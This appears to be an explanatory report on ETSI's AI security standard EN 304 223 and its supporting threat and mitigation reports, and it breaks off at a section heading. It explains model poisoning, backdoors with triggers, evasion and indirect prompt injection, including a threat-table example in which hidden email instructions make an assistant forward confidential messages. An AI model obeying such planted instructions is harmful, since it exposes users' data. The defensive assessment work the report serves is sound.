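# ETSI's Securing AI work: from threat reports to baseline cyber security requirements, and how far conformity can be checked

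## ETSI's document types, and what conformity assessment means

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European Standard on protecting AI from attack. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and contain 72 numbered provisions. Most provisions put a duty on one or more of three roles: the Developer, who creates or adapts the AI; the System Operator, who deploys and maintains it; and the Data Custodian, who controls the data. One organisation can hold several of these roles. The standard covers generative AI and older kinds, but not systems that academics build purely for research.

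Some provisions of the baseline standard, EN 304 223, are easier to check than others. Provision 5.2.2-4 requires Developers and System Operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, and an assessor can look for one on the organisation's website in minutes. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires them to ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks, which an assessor cannot check until somebody decides which attacks count, how strong they are and how much damage amounts to failure. How far an assessor can check a provision depends on what sort of document EN 304 223 is, on the verb in the provision, and on how much the provision specifies in advance.

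### ETSI and its documents

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a non-profit association under French law, based in Sophia Antipolis in the south of France. Its members include manufacturers, network operators, government administrations, universities and consultancies. They decide what to standardise, and each new piece of work needs the support of at least four members, according to ETSI's *Standards making process*. EU law also recognises two other European standards organisations, according to ETSI's *The Standards Ecosystem* (2023): CEN, which covers most fields of industry, and CENELEC, which covers electrical technology.

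ETSI classifies its documents by content and by who approves them, under the Directives that govern its work (ETSI, 2026). Informative documents explain or advise, while normative documents set requirements. Four types matter for AI security.

| Type | Content | Who approves it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group report (GR) | Informative | An industry specification group | GR SAI 004, a statement of the problem |
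| Technical report (TR) | Informative | A technical committee | TR 104 128, the guide to meeting the baseline standard |
| Technical specification (TS) | Normative | A technical committee | TS 104 223, the first edition of the baseline standard |
| European Standard (EN) | Normative | National standards organisations, by vote | EN 304 223, the baseline standard |

A European Standard has wider consent behind it than a technical specification, even when their texts are nearly the same. After the committee approves a draft, each national standards organisation consults in its own country and casts a vote weighted by country. The draft passes if at least 71% of the weighted votes cast are in favour. National bodies must then publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. For EN 304 223, the deadline for doing so was 30 September 2026. Neither approval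 nor national adoption obliges a company to follow the standard.

A European Standard is a harmonised standard only if the European Commission has requested it in support of a law and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. EN 304 223 went through the approval procedure for standards that ETSI's own members propose.

The Directives also advise using a technical specification where speed matters and, for emerging technologies, waiting until the provisions are "stable" before making them a European Standard. The vote on EN 304 223 opened on 8 September 2025, five months after the technical specification came out. That is not long to test provisions on AI security in use, so an assessor cannot infer from the change of status that they were tried on many systems in between.

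### From industry group to technical committee

ETSI's work on securing AI began in an industry specification group, a kind of working group that members can set up quickly and that outside organisations can join by signing an agreement. ETSI announced that the founders of the group, called Securing Artificial Intelligence, included the telecoms companies BT, Huawei and Telefónica, Cadzow Communications, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The group first met on 23 October 2019. Converge Digest, a trade publication, listed its three aims: to defend AI systems against attack, to counter attackers who use AI, and to use AI in defence. EN 304 223 serves the first of these aims.

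ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), the group's first publication, was a group report on how attackers target AI. Its disclaimer attributes the contents to the members who took part, not necessarily to ETSI's whole membership.

In October 2023 ETSI announced that the group would become a technical committee. ETSI (2023) explained that its rules bar industry groups from work covered by a standardisation request, the Commission's formal request for standards in support of EU law or policy. A technical committee can respond to such a request, and ETSI hoped to do so for the EU's AI Act. The committee met on 4 December 2023, elected Scott Cadzow as its chair and adopted 11 work items, some of them inherited from the group, as ETSI (2023) reported three days later. In May 2025, Cadzow (2025) told a workshop in *A view from ETSI TC SAI* that ETSI had still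 not been invited to work on the request for that Act.

The move from an industry group to a technical committee changed the kind of document the work could lead to. An industry group can approve its own reports and specifications, but a draft European Standard goes to the national vote from a technical committee. The committee also gave older reports a new status. It reissued the 2020 problem statement as a technical report, TR 104 221, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025). Three months later it published its baseline requirements, taken almost word for word from a voluntary UK code of practice.

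| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | The industry group on Securing Artificial Intelligence holds its first meeting |
| December 2020 | The group publishes its first report, GR SAI 004 |
| December 2023 | The technical committee takes over the group's work |
| April 2025 | The committee publishes TS 104 223 |
| September to December 2025 | National standards organisations consult and vote on the European Standard |
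| December 2025 | ETSI publishes EN 304 223 |

ETSI keeps the serial number when a technical specification becomes a European Standard, so TS 104 223 and EN 304 223, in the last rows, end in the same five digits.

### "Shall", "should", "may" and "can"

ETSI's drafting rules, which are part of its Directives, give fixed meanings to several verbs, and the baseline standard adopts those meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement "strictly to be followed in order to conform to the standard". "Should" marks a recommendation, where the drafters prefer one course but leave others open. "May" gives permission. "Can" means only that something is possible. ETSI allows "must" only in direct quotation.

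A provision with at least one "shall" is mandatory, and anyone claiming conformity has to meet it where it applies. A provision with only "should" is advisory. For example, Developers "shall" ensure that every model they release has gone through security testing (5.2.5-1). Developers and System Operators "should" use independent testers (5.2.5-2.1), so a company that tests only with its own staff can still claim conformity.

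Many provisions mix the verbs, so the assessor has to read them sentence by sentence. Under 5.1.3-1, Developers and System Operators "shall" analyse threats and manage risks, but their threat modelling "should" cover attacks specific to AI. An analysis that omits one of the attacks named there departs from a recommendation but does not fail the provision for that reason alone. Under 5.2.4-3, Developers "should" keep a log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that steer a model, and "can" make the log available to others. Sharing the log is therefore neither required nor recommended. No provision uses "may".

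Notes are a small trap. One under Principle 10 reads that pre-deployment testing "is to be considered", and the drafting rules list "is to" as an occasional substitute for "shall". The same rules forbid requirements in notes, so this one binds nobody. (Provision 5.2.5-2 requires System Operators to test before deployment in any case.)

ETSI does not allow requirements in informative documents, including its technical and group reports. In its help pages for drafters, it rules out "shall", "must" and any other wording that implies a requirement in these reports, and recommends the plain present tense. A report therefore sets no requirements that anyone could conform to or fail to meet. The guide, TR 104 128, gives examples of how to meet each provision, but an assessor has no ground for failing a company that has found another way.

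The conformance specification, TS 104 216, is a technical specification, which is a normative document type. ETSI describes it as guidance on how to evaluate systems against the baseline standard, EN 304 223. But EN 304 223 lists it only as an informative reference, meaning that it may help the reader but is not required for conformance. EN 304 223 lists no normative references, so it contains every requirement that a system must meet to conform.

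### What conformity assessment involves

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) uses the vocabulary of the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, in which the object of an assessment can be a product, process, system, set of data, design, claim, person or organisation, or a combination of these. An assessment can also find that the requirements are not met.

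The breadth of that list matters because the provisions of EN 304 223 apply to different kinds of object. Provision 5.1.1-1 covers an organisation's training programme, 5.2.4-1.2 covers the files that make up a model, and 5.4.2-1 covers the logs of a running system. A company that claims conformity for its "AI system" is therefore also making a claim about its staff and procedures.

CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* divides assessment into five functions: selection, determination, review, decision and attestation. Provision 5.4.2-1, for example, requires System Operators to log system and user actions to support, among other things, the investigation of incidents. In selection, the assessor plans the check and chooses which servers and weeks to sample. In determination, the assessor gathers evidence by reading the logs, or by performing an action on the system and looking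 for the matching entry. Review is a check that the evidence is suitable and sufficient, since a week of logs from one of ten servers may be little evidence about the other nine. The decision is whether the requirement is met, and the attestation is a statement of conformity that others can rely on.

An assessor can do a record check, which means reading the logging policy and interviewing the staff who apply it, or a system test, which means performing an action that should be logged and looking for the log entry. The two can give different results. A sound policy is weak evidence that a server is keeping logs, because somebody may have switched logging off.

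Three kinds of party can assess conformity: the maker or supplier assessing its own system (first party), a user or purchaser (second party), and an independent body (third party). Strictly speaking, only a third party certifies. The maker usually has the best access to the evidence and the strongest interest in the result. A purchaser's access depends on its contract.

CEN's neutrality principle requires drafters to write every standard so that any of the three parties can assess conformity with it. The standard must give all the information needed for the evaluation, and any rule about who carries it out belongs in a separate document. The principle binds CEN's committees, not ETSI's, but it is still a useful test for EN 304 223. The standard doesn't reserve the assessment for any party, and ETSI has put the method of evaluation in a separate document. It is less clear that the standard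 gives all the information an evaluation needs. Where model weights or training data could be confidential, for example, 5.2.1-4.2 requires Developers to put "proportionate protections" in place, and a supplier and its customer could disagree about whether the same safeguards are proportionate.

### What makes a requirement checkable

Under ETSI's drafting rules, a clause that sets requirements must contain the relevant characteristics of the product, process or service, and limiting values for those that can be measured. Combined with the idea of an object of assessment, this rule gives a working test. A requirement is checkable if it names an object, an observable property of that object, and a criterion that separates a pass from a fail.

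ISO/IEC 17000 allows specified requirements to be general, so both of CEN's examples, "at least 300 h watertight" and "safe", qualify. The first gives a property and a criterion and lacks only an object. The second gives neither a property nor a criterion, so someone has to supply what is missing before anyone can assess it.

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 does well on this test. It requires Developers to release cryptographic hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, for the model components they make available to others. The components are the object and the published hash is the property. The criterion is easy to infer because the assessor can compute each component's hash and compare it with the published one. Provision 5.2.2-2 partly meets the test. It requires a Developer who offers outside customers an API, an interface through which the customers' software can query the model, to apply controls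 against attacks that come through it, such as a rate limit. An assessor can observe whether a limit exists, but has no figure to compare it with. Provision 5.1.2-2, on withstanding attacks, specifies only the object, which is the system.

None of the 72 provisions contains a numerical limit. This need not be a drafting fault, since ETSI set out to write high-level provisions for all kinds of AI, and a single figure for robustness would hardly suit both a chatbot and a system that reads X-rays. But without limits in the standard, the assessor has to choose the pass criterion, or the parties have to agree on it beforehand, so two competent assessors can reach different verdicts on the same system.

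Whether a provision is mandatory has little to do with how easy it is to check. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends that Developers record the source of training data, such as a web page address, and the date and time they obtained it. An assessor could verify that in an afternoon. The duty to withstand attacks is mandatory but harder to check. An assessment that covers only what is easy to check will therefore tend to collect evidence on the wrong provisions.

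### The attacks that the provisions address

Six kinds of attack recur in work on AI security. ETSI's baseline standard defines two of them, poisoning and model inversion, but not the other four.

Evasion alters a model's input to make the model give a wrong output, as when a fraudster adjusts a payment's details until a detection model fails to flag it. Poisoning corrupts the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Prompt injection plants instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The injection is indirect if the text arrives in something the model fetches, such as a web page or an email.

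The other three attacks extract information. In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy of it. In model inversion, the attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs. In membership inference, the attacker determines whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.

ETSI's definitions affect what an assessor can demand under 5.1.2-2. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs to cause errors or unintended outcomes, and counts poisoning as one type. Evasion and prompt injection also fit that definition. Model inversion, which ETSI calls a privacy attack, does not fit it well because it leaves the model working as intended. So do extraction and membership inference, so on a strict reading the duty to withstand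 adversarial attacks covers none of the three. Other provisions cover them, but mostly less strictly. Developers *should* evaluate whether outputs let users reverse engineer the model or its training data (5.2.5-4), and only those who offer an API to outsiders *shall* apply controls against attacks made through it.

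## Using ETSI's reports to list threats and choose defences

Provision 5.1.3-1 requires Developers and System Operators to analyse threats but lets them choose the method. Between 2020 and 2022, ETSI's industry group published four reports that they can use for this analysis, although the baseline standard does not cite them. The technical committee has since reissued all four.

| Subject | First edition | Current edition | Use in a threat analysis |
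|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | GR SAI 004, December 2020 | TR 104 221, January 2025 | Finding weak points at each stage of a system's life |
| Threat ontology | GR SAI 001, January 2022 | TS 104 050, March 2025 | Stating who attacks what, and to what end |
| Data supply chain | GR SAI 002, August 2021 | TR 104 048 | Tracing how poisoned data reaches a model |
| Mitigation strategies | GR SAI 005, March 2021 | TR 104 222, July 2024 | Choosing defences |

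The reports' new numbers and dates can make their content look more recent than it is. Most of the technical content dates from 2022 or earlier, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use. The reports therefore help more with a system that classifies images, emails or payments than with one that converses or acts for its users.

### Weak points along the lifecycle

In the problem statement, ETSI divides the life of a machine learning system into stages and considers which of three properties an attacker can damage at each. Confidentiality means that only authorised people have access to information, integrity means that information and processing are accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it. The first two columns below follow ETSI's table, and the third gives an example for each stage.

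| Stage | Properties at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Integrity | An attacker plants false records in a source that the Developer collects from |
| Data curation | Integrity | An attacker changes labels while staff prepare the data |
| Model design | Generic issues only | Ordinary software security applies |
| Software build | Generic issues only | Ordinary software security applies |
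| Training | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | An attacker builds a hidden behaviour into the model |
| Testing | Availability | The test set lacks the inputs that make the model fail |
| Deployment | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | A user's queries reveal whether a patient's file was in the training data |
| Upgrades | Integrity, availability | New parameters set off a behaviour that an attacker planted during training |

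ETSI considers training the most critical stage because it sets the system's baseline behaviour. An attacker who gains access at this stage can reduce the model's accuracy and can also use the model to steal data. In one attack on confidentiality, the attacker adds synthetic inputs to the training set, with labels that encode pieces of the original data. The model learns these along with the genuine examples. The attacker later submits the synthetic inputs to the trained model and decodes the labels it returns. With 16 possible labels, each query yields four bits. An attacker who knows something about the model's parameters can instead hide data in their unused bits.

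A backdoor is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular pattern in the input, called a trigger. The attacker has to embed the backdoor during training and then present the trigger when the model is in use. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor. A company can also acquire a backdoor by adapting someone else's pre-trained model.

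Poisoning can target the data set, the learning algorithm or the model itself. Federated learning, in which several parties train on their own data and combine the results, makes the algorithm vulnerable because any party can submit a manipulated contribution. An attacker poisons the model by altering or replacing its files, which is close to a conventional break-in.

ETSI also grades attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a zero knowledge attack, the attacker sees only the system's inputs and outputs, while in a full knowledge attack the attacker also knows its design and internal workings. A threat analysis should state which level of knowledge it assumes, because a model that resists an outsider with a customer account may fail against a former employee who kept a copy of it.

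ETSI's chapter on real-world attacks gives an assessor little help in judging how likely an attack is. Only two of its six cases concern attacks on AI, and both come from research. Florian Tramèr and colleagues identified nine classes of attack on ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their content, and fooled classifiers that were on the market. Stuart Millar and colleagues built a malware detector that withstood four ways of disguising malicious code in tests on almost 70,000 samples, so their case is about a defence. The other four cases (deepfakes, imitation handwriting, synthetic voices and chatbots that mimic a person's speech) concern people who misuse AI, while the baseline standard is about protecting AI. The nearest thing to an incident appears elsewhere, under bias. In 2016, internet trolls manipulated a newly launched chatbot, which was posting highly offensive messages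 within hours.

The 2025 reissue changed the tone more than the content. In 2020, ETSI called practical attacks with real motive and impact "less common" than theoretical ones. By 2025, it described them as increasing, particularly those that use generative AI or impersonate somebody. The new edition adds a "Results" stage to the lifecycle, but no matching row in the table, and includes the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system and its testing duties for high-risk systems. It also adds three numbered references: the first edition, the AI Act, and a threat forecast by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Because the attack types and cases stayed the same, citing the 2025 edition does not show that a company's list of threats is up to date.

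### From a list to an ontology

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) connects attacks to attackers, weaknesses and each other, which a list of attacks does not do. An ontology describes the concepts in a field and all the relations between them, such as "enacts" and "protects". Threats are usually classified in a taxonomy, which has only the relation "is a", as in "forgery is a manipulation" and "manipulation is a threat". An ontology can also express that an attacker often has to intercept data before impersonating an authorised user, which a taxonomy cannot easily do.

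ETSI builds its model on a sentence from TS 102 165-1, an older risk analysis method: a threat agent enacts an attack against a weakness to exploit a vulnerability. The parts of that sentence are the dimensions of a threat, and the analyst has to consider AI under each of them, both as a tool for attackers and as a means of defence.

Each entry in a threat analysis becomes a full sentence rather than a heading such as "data poisoning". For example, "A competitor with a customer account submits false labels through the feedback form, and the model retrains on the form's data every week" names an agent, a weakness and an asset, so the reader can see where a countermeasure might go.

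ETSI (2025) groups attackers' goals by whether they make a model *do*, *learn* or *reveal* the wrong thing. Evasion belongs under "do", poisoning and backdoors under "learn", and theft of the model or inference about its training data under "reveal". Attackers often combine these goals, for example by stealing a model to develop evasion attacks on the copy. ETSI adds a goal that checklists tend to omit, reputational compromise, in which the attacker tries to destroy trust in the system, for example by flooding a security analyst with false alarms until the analyst stops believing the tool.

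The ontology also covers part of what the problem statement leaves to ordinary software security. ETSI describes attackers who edit a model's training code, causing damage wherever the model later runs. It warns that adapting a poisoned pre-trained model with clean local data does not necessarily remove the poison. Undoing the effect of malicious data in a finished model is extremely difficult without significant retraining, so an analyst should treat poisoning as hard to reverse.

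ETSI lists five classes of actor: data owners, system or model providers, training data providers, consumers and outsiders. In its example of a face recognition service, the outsiders include the organisation's guests. The baseline standard has only three responsible roles because it assigns duties. Guests and attackers have no duties under it, but they still belong in the threat analysis.

ETSI's claim that attackers' use of AI makes an attack more likely but does not change its impact is reasonable for a single fraud, such as the case it cites in which an imitated voice cost an energy company $240,000. But ETSI also expects attacks to grow in scale, and an attack that reaches a thousand customers does more total harm than one that reaches ten. An analyst should therefore estimate the loss for the whole campaign as well as for each victim.

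ETSI (2022) published the first edition of the ontology as a group report, which could not set requirements. The specification requires AI to be considered in each dimension of a threat, and an AI agent in adversarial mode to be modelled as a special kind of threat agent. "Agent" here means an AI attacker that observes, reacts and learns, not an assistant that carries out tasks for a user. The specification also has two normative references, to TS 102 165-1 and to the international vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989. It provides a shared vocabulary and a firm link to an established method of risk analysis, but its requirements apply to whoever draws up the threat model, and an assessor cannot test a system against them.

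### Poisoning through the data supply chain

Conventional security restricts access to sensitive components. In its report on data supply chains, ETSI (2021) explains that this is harder for AI because a Developer continually needs large amounts of representative data and often gets them from outside. An attacker can add malicious samples (data injection), alter existing ones (data modification) or change their labels (label modification). ETSI mentions in its ontology that attackers can also target the order of the data. Checks on individual records would miss reordering, because every record is intact.

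Generic poisoning degrades the whole model, while targeted poisoning makes it misbehave in one chosen way, which is harder to notice. Both can also harm other systems that depend on the model. If an attacker compromises a language model that prepares text for an email classifier, phishing emails may get past the classifier even though nobody tampered with its training data. The analyst therefore has to trace data forwards to every model and system that depends on it, as well as back to its source.

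In 2021, ETSI found no legal, policy or standards framework specifically for the security of these supply chains. The abstract of ETSI's successor report, TR 104 048, describes much the same survey of data sources and sharing protocols. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint information sheet from government agencies, covers risks to data integrity at various stages of AI development. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partner agencies covers models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. An analyst who uses only ETSI's report could miss threats outside the data, such as a compromised software library.

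### How the mitigation report sorts defences

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) sorts defences by the attack they address and by whether they change the model. Training attacks (poisoning and backdoors) happen during development. Inference attacks happen once the model is in use and consist of evasion, model stealing (also called model extraction) and data extraction, which covers model inversion and membership inference.

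| Attack | Defences that change the model or its training | Defences that leave the model as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Better data; removal of harmful records; blocking their effect during training | Combining the outputs of several models |
| Backdoor | The same checks on data; finding triggers; repairing the model | Detecting or disabling triggers in inputs; testing the model for backdoors |
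| Evasion | Preprocessing data; hardening the model; measuring robustness | Detecting manipulated inputs; restoring inputs or outputs |
| Model stealing | Watermarks that help to prove ownership | Query limits; detecting suspicious queries; less detailed outputs; fingerprints |
| Data extraction | Disguising personal data; training with privacy guarantees | Query limits; less informative confidence scores |

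The right-hand column matters most to a System Operator who buys a finished model and cannot retrain it. If nobody can update a deployed model, the only possible defences are those that leave it unchanged. In one sentence, which appears in both editions, ETSI says that only defences that change the model are possible in this case, but by its own definitions it must mean the opposite.

### Defences against training attacks

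According to ETSI (2021), poisoning is easy to detect in testing if the data are stable and the Developer seldom updates the model. The test set has to be large and representative, and the Developer should measure performance for each class as well as overall, since a targeted attack may harm only one class. Poisoning is harder to detect in spam filters and malware scanners. Their inputs change constantly, so their Developers must keep retraining them on new data in a setting where attackers are common.

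*Data sanitisation* removes records that harm the model. In the earliest method, Reject on Negative Impact, the Developer trains the model with and without each record and discards the records that lower performance. This is slow because a set of 100,000 records needs roughly 100,000 training runs. A later method groups records by origin and tests each group, so records from 50 sources need only about 50 runs. This method depends on accurate information about origin, which an attacker may be able to falsify.

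*Activation clustering* searches the training data for backdoor triggers. The Developer runs the training examples through the model and records the activity of the neurons in the last hidden layer. An algorithm then groups the examples by this activity. Examples that contain a trigger tend to form their own group, because the model processes them differently from clean examples. The Developer deletes that group and retrains the model. ETSI cautions that such statistical differences may occur only in particular data sets.

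*STRIP* looks for triggers in live inputs, so a System Operator can use it without access to the model's parameters. The system makes many altered copies of an input and has the model classify each of them. For a clean input the answers vary, while a trigger tends to force the same answer whatever else changes. A simple version of the test calculates the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

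Here pᵢ is the share of copies that the model puts in class i. If 100 copies spread evenly over four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. If all 100 fall into one class, it is 0, and the system flags the input. The method needs many queries for every input, and it assumes that the trigger works however the input changes, which is not true of every backdoor.

Other tools also rest on assumptions that an attacker can violate. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change to an input that would make the model assign it to each class, and flags a class if the change is unusually small. It fails when triggers vary in size. An assessor who reads "we scanned the model for backdoors" should therefore ask which kinds of trigger the scan can find.

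### Defences against inference attacks

*Adversarial training* is one of the most prominent defences against evasion. For each training example x with correct label y, the Developer looks for the change δ that most increases the model's error L, subject to a limit ε on the size of the change. The Developer then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the error on the altered example. Over the whole training set, the aim is to find

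min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The search for δ usually uses projected gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that raises the error, and pulls the input back within ε whenever the total change exceeds it. ETSI rates the resulting robustness as comparatively good, even against attackers who know about the defence. But training takes longer, and it protects only against changes no larger than ε. Measures of distance also match human perception poorly, so an attacker can make a change that is large by the chosen measure but that a person would hardly notice.

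A Developer can sometimes prove that no change smaller than a given size will alter the model's answer to a particular input. Exact proofs with logic solvers work only for small networks. Approximate methods can handle networks of practical size, but they may fail to certify an input that is safe. *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to the training data and gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. All such proofs depend on the threat model, so a proof about small changes to pixels does not cover a sticker placed over a tenth of the image.

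The simplest defence against model stealing is to limit the number of queries in a given period. *PRADA* analyses the queries themselves and raises an alarm when a client's queries depart from the roughly normal distribution that ordinary users' queries follow. It detected every earlier extraction attack without a false alarm, but an attacker can evade it by imitating that distribution. A watermark, which is a secret pattern that the Developer teaches the model to recognise, can help the owner prove a theft afterwards. It does not prevent the theft, which may go unnoticed if the thief keeps the copy private.

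*Differentially private training* protects the people whose records are in the training data. At each step, the training algorithm adds random noise to the gradients, the calculations that determine how the parameters change, so that no single record has much influence on the finished model. This makes it hard for an attacker to tell whether a given record was in the training set. The guarantee is mathematical, but the noise significantly reduces accuracy for large models and data with many variables. A hospital might reasonably decide not to accept this loss in a diagnostic system, in which case its threat analysis should record the decision and the remaining risk. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC (SAI); Privacy aspects of AI/ML systems* (2024) covers further remedies, including encryption methods that allow computation on encrypted data.

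### Attackers who adapt

ETSI acknowledges that most defences against evasion target specific attacks and that attackers who learn how a defence works can easily break it. For example, researchers proposed compressing images to remove malicious alterations, and others soon showed how to make alterations that survive the compression. Defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the output probabilities of a first, proved less effective once attackers adapted to it. Methods that hide the gradients an attacker needs also became less effective, because attackers learned to estimate them.

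The evidence behind many of the defences is also narrow. Researchers tested several of them on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. ETSI notes that most of the approaches come from academic settings and make assumptions that users need to consider. It adds that researchers are still studying how defences interfere with one another. The 2024 edition did not update the survey, and the newest of its 96 references is from 2021.

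Defences for language models have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions. Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates close to zero.

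However, ETSI reasonably argues that a defence that an adaptive attacker can break may still be good enough for some uses, because adapting takes effort and is therefore less likely in practice. The strength of this argument depends on how much effort is needed, and ETSI's own threat ontology describes attackers who use AI to automate work they once did by hand. The argument may still hold for a low-value target, but for a payment system or a widely used assistant, an analyst should assume that attackers will study the defence. A success rate from the paper that introduced a defence is evidence only about the attacks tested in that paper.

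### Prompt injection, agents and newer lists

Neither edition of the problem statement mentions prompt injection, and the mitigation report contains no defence against it. Both editions of the ontology cover only software that performs specific, pre-defined tasks, which leaves out general-purpose models and the agents built on them. An agent that reads web pages, runs code and sends messages presents a different problem from a classifier, because a successful attacker can use the agent's permissions as well as cause a wrong answer.

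The ontology can still cover indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider makes the model do the wrong thing, but defences against evasion don't work well against it. Adversarial training against altered images needs a limit on how much an attacker can change the input, and there is no comparable limit for a web page the attacker writes from scratch. Restricting what the agent can do is often more dependable than trying to recognise every malicious instruction.

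ETSI's newer documents close part of the gap. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, an online overview of the baseline standard, lists indirect prompt injection among the AI-specific risks that the standard recognises. A separate report, TR 104 066, covers security testing. An analyst has to look outside ETSI for a fuller list of attacks on language models and agents. ENISA's *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* (2024) refers readers to NIST and OWASP for ways to detect and prevent such attacks, but warns that users need to adapt the methods to their own case.

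OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models. The same list includes excessive agency, or giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list for agents. These lists are short and suit a first pass at listing threats.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of case studies and of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI. ATLAS grew out of a threat matrix that ETSI cited in its data supply chain report. The case studies make ATLAS a better source than ETSI's problem statement for judging whether an attack happens in practice.

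NIST, the US standards institute, published a revised taxonomy of attacks and defences in March 2025. It treats predictive and generative AI separately and covers indirect prompt injection. ETSI's 2025 problem statement lists the draft of this taxonomy in its bibliography, although NIST had issued a final version a year earlier.

### Building the threat table

An analyst can combine this material in a threat table. The analyst starts with the assets, including data, models, permissions and people's trust in the system, and goes through the lifecycle to find where an attacker could reach each one. Each entry follows the form given in the ontology (who does what to which asset), and the analyst uses the newer lists to add attacks that ETSI's reports omit. For each attack, the analyst then chooses a defence that the organisation can apply. If the organisation bought a finished model, this is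 usually a defence that leaves the model unchanged. The last column records what could still go wrong.

Suppose a company filters phishing emails for its customers. It has adapted a supplier's language model, retrains the filter every week on customers' reports, and lets customers check single emails through an API. It has also just added an assistant that summarises emails and can send replies. Part of its table might look like this.

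| Asset | Stage | Attack | Defence | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' reports, which serve as training labels | Data acquisition | Attackers open accounts and report phishing emails as safe | Group reports by account and test each group's effect before retraining | Attackers spread false reports over many accounts |
| The supplier's language model | Training | The model arrives with a backdoor | Compare file hashes with the supplier's; test the model for triggers | The backdoor was there before the supplier computed the hash, and the test does not cover its kind of trigger |
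| The filter's verdicts | Deployment | Attackers reword a phishing email until it passes | Add reworded phishing emails to the training data | Attackers find wording unlike any in the training data |
| The filter's model | Deployment | A customer copies the model through the API and tries out phishing emails on the copy | Limit queries; watch for unusual patterns | Slow queries that resemble normal use escape notice |
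| Customers' emails in the training data | Deployment | An attacker determines whether a particular email was in the training set | Train with differential privacy; return verdicts without scores | The company weakens the privacy setting to preserve accuracy |
| Analysts' trust in the filter | Deployment | Attackers send harmless emails that set off alarms | Track false alarms by sender | Analysts start to ignore alarms before anyone sees the pattern |
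| Customers' mailboxes | Deployment | Hidden instructions in an email make the assistant forward confidential messages | Require the customer's approval before the assistant sends anything | The customer approves a message without reading it |

The last two rows show why ETSI's mitigation report is not enough on its own. The report offers no defence against an attack on analysts' trust, although the ontology describes such an attack. The attack on mailboxes comes from the newer lists.

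The entries for residual risk name the circumstances in which each defence would fail, because an assessor could not check an entry that said only "low" or "acceptable". To check the entry on false reports, an assessor could submit a batch of false reports from many new accounts to a copy of the system and see whether the filter changes. That entry also gives the company a reason to watch for sudden growth in new accounts.

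Provision 5.1.3-1 does not require a table like this one, but a missing row is a good reason to ask questions. If the phishing company drew up its table before adding the assistant and never revised it, the table has no row for customers' mailboxes, and the company has not analysed the threats to its current system.

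## How the UK code of practice became a European Standard

Civil servants at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drafted most of what is now EN 304 223. They wrote it as a voluntary code, and ETSI's committee adopted their provisions with very few changes. The vagueness of some provisions therefore dates from the UK's drafting in 2024.

| Date | Document | What happened to the text |
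|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | NCSC guidelines | They supplied the starting point |
| May 2024 | Draft UK code | DSIT set out 12 principles |
| January 2025 | UK code | DSIT rewrote many provisions and added a principle |
| April 2025 | TS 104 223 | ETSI made small changes and listed 21 normative references |
| September 2025 | Draft EN 304 223 | ETSI made all the references informative |
| December 2025 | EN 304 223 | The provisions stayed the same |

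### From guidelines to a draft code

The NCSC published its *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, according to the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The call for views opened on 15 May 2024 and contained the draft code, which DSIT based on the guidelines. DSIT also copied some passages from the guidelines into the draft as boxes of further advice.

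DSIT also commissioned research. Mindgard, an AI security company, reviewed 67 sources and found 45 distinct recommendations. IFF Research surveyed 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, and 47% had no cyber security practices specifically for AI. A risk assessment collected 22 examples of attacks, only a few of which had happened outside research. These studies are reasonable evidence that businesses lacked guidance, but weaker evidence for any particular provision, because a recommendation that appears in many documents has not necessarily prevented any attacks.

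The government also considered regulation, but put it off until it had more evidence and more international agreement. It wanted industry to lead any certification scheme, and to wait until countries had agreed on the requirements. It considered a form on which AI companies would tell customers how they had secured a product, which would have given purchasers something to check, but rejected it, citing the burden on companies and possible legal liability.

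The remaining plan was to publish a voluntary code and then base a global standard on it. The UK government intended to send the revised code to ETSI in September 2024. It had still not done so when it published the final code on 31 January 2025, but the code's web page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), already gave the numbers of the planned ETSI documents, TS 104 223 and TR 104 128.

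### What the consultation found

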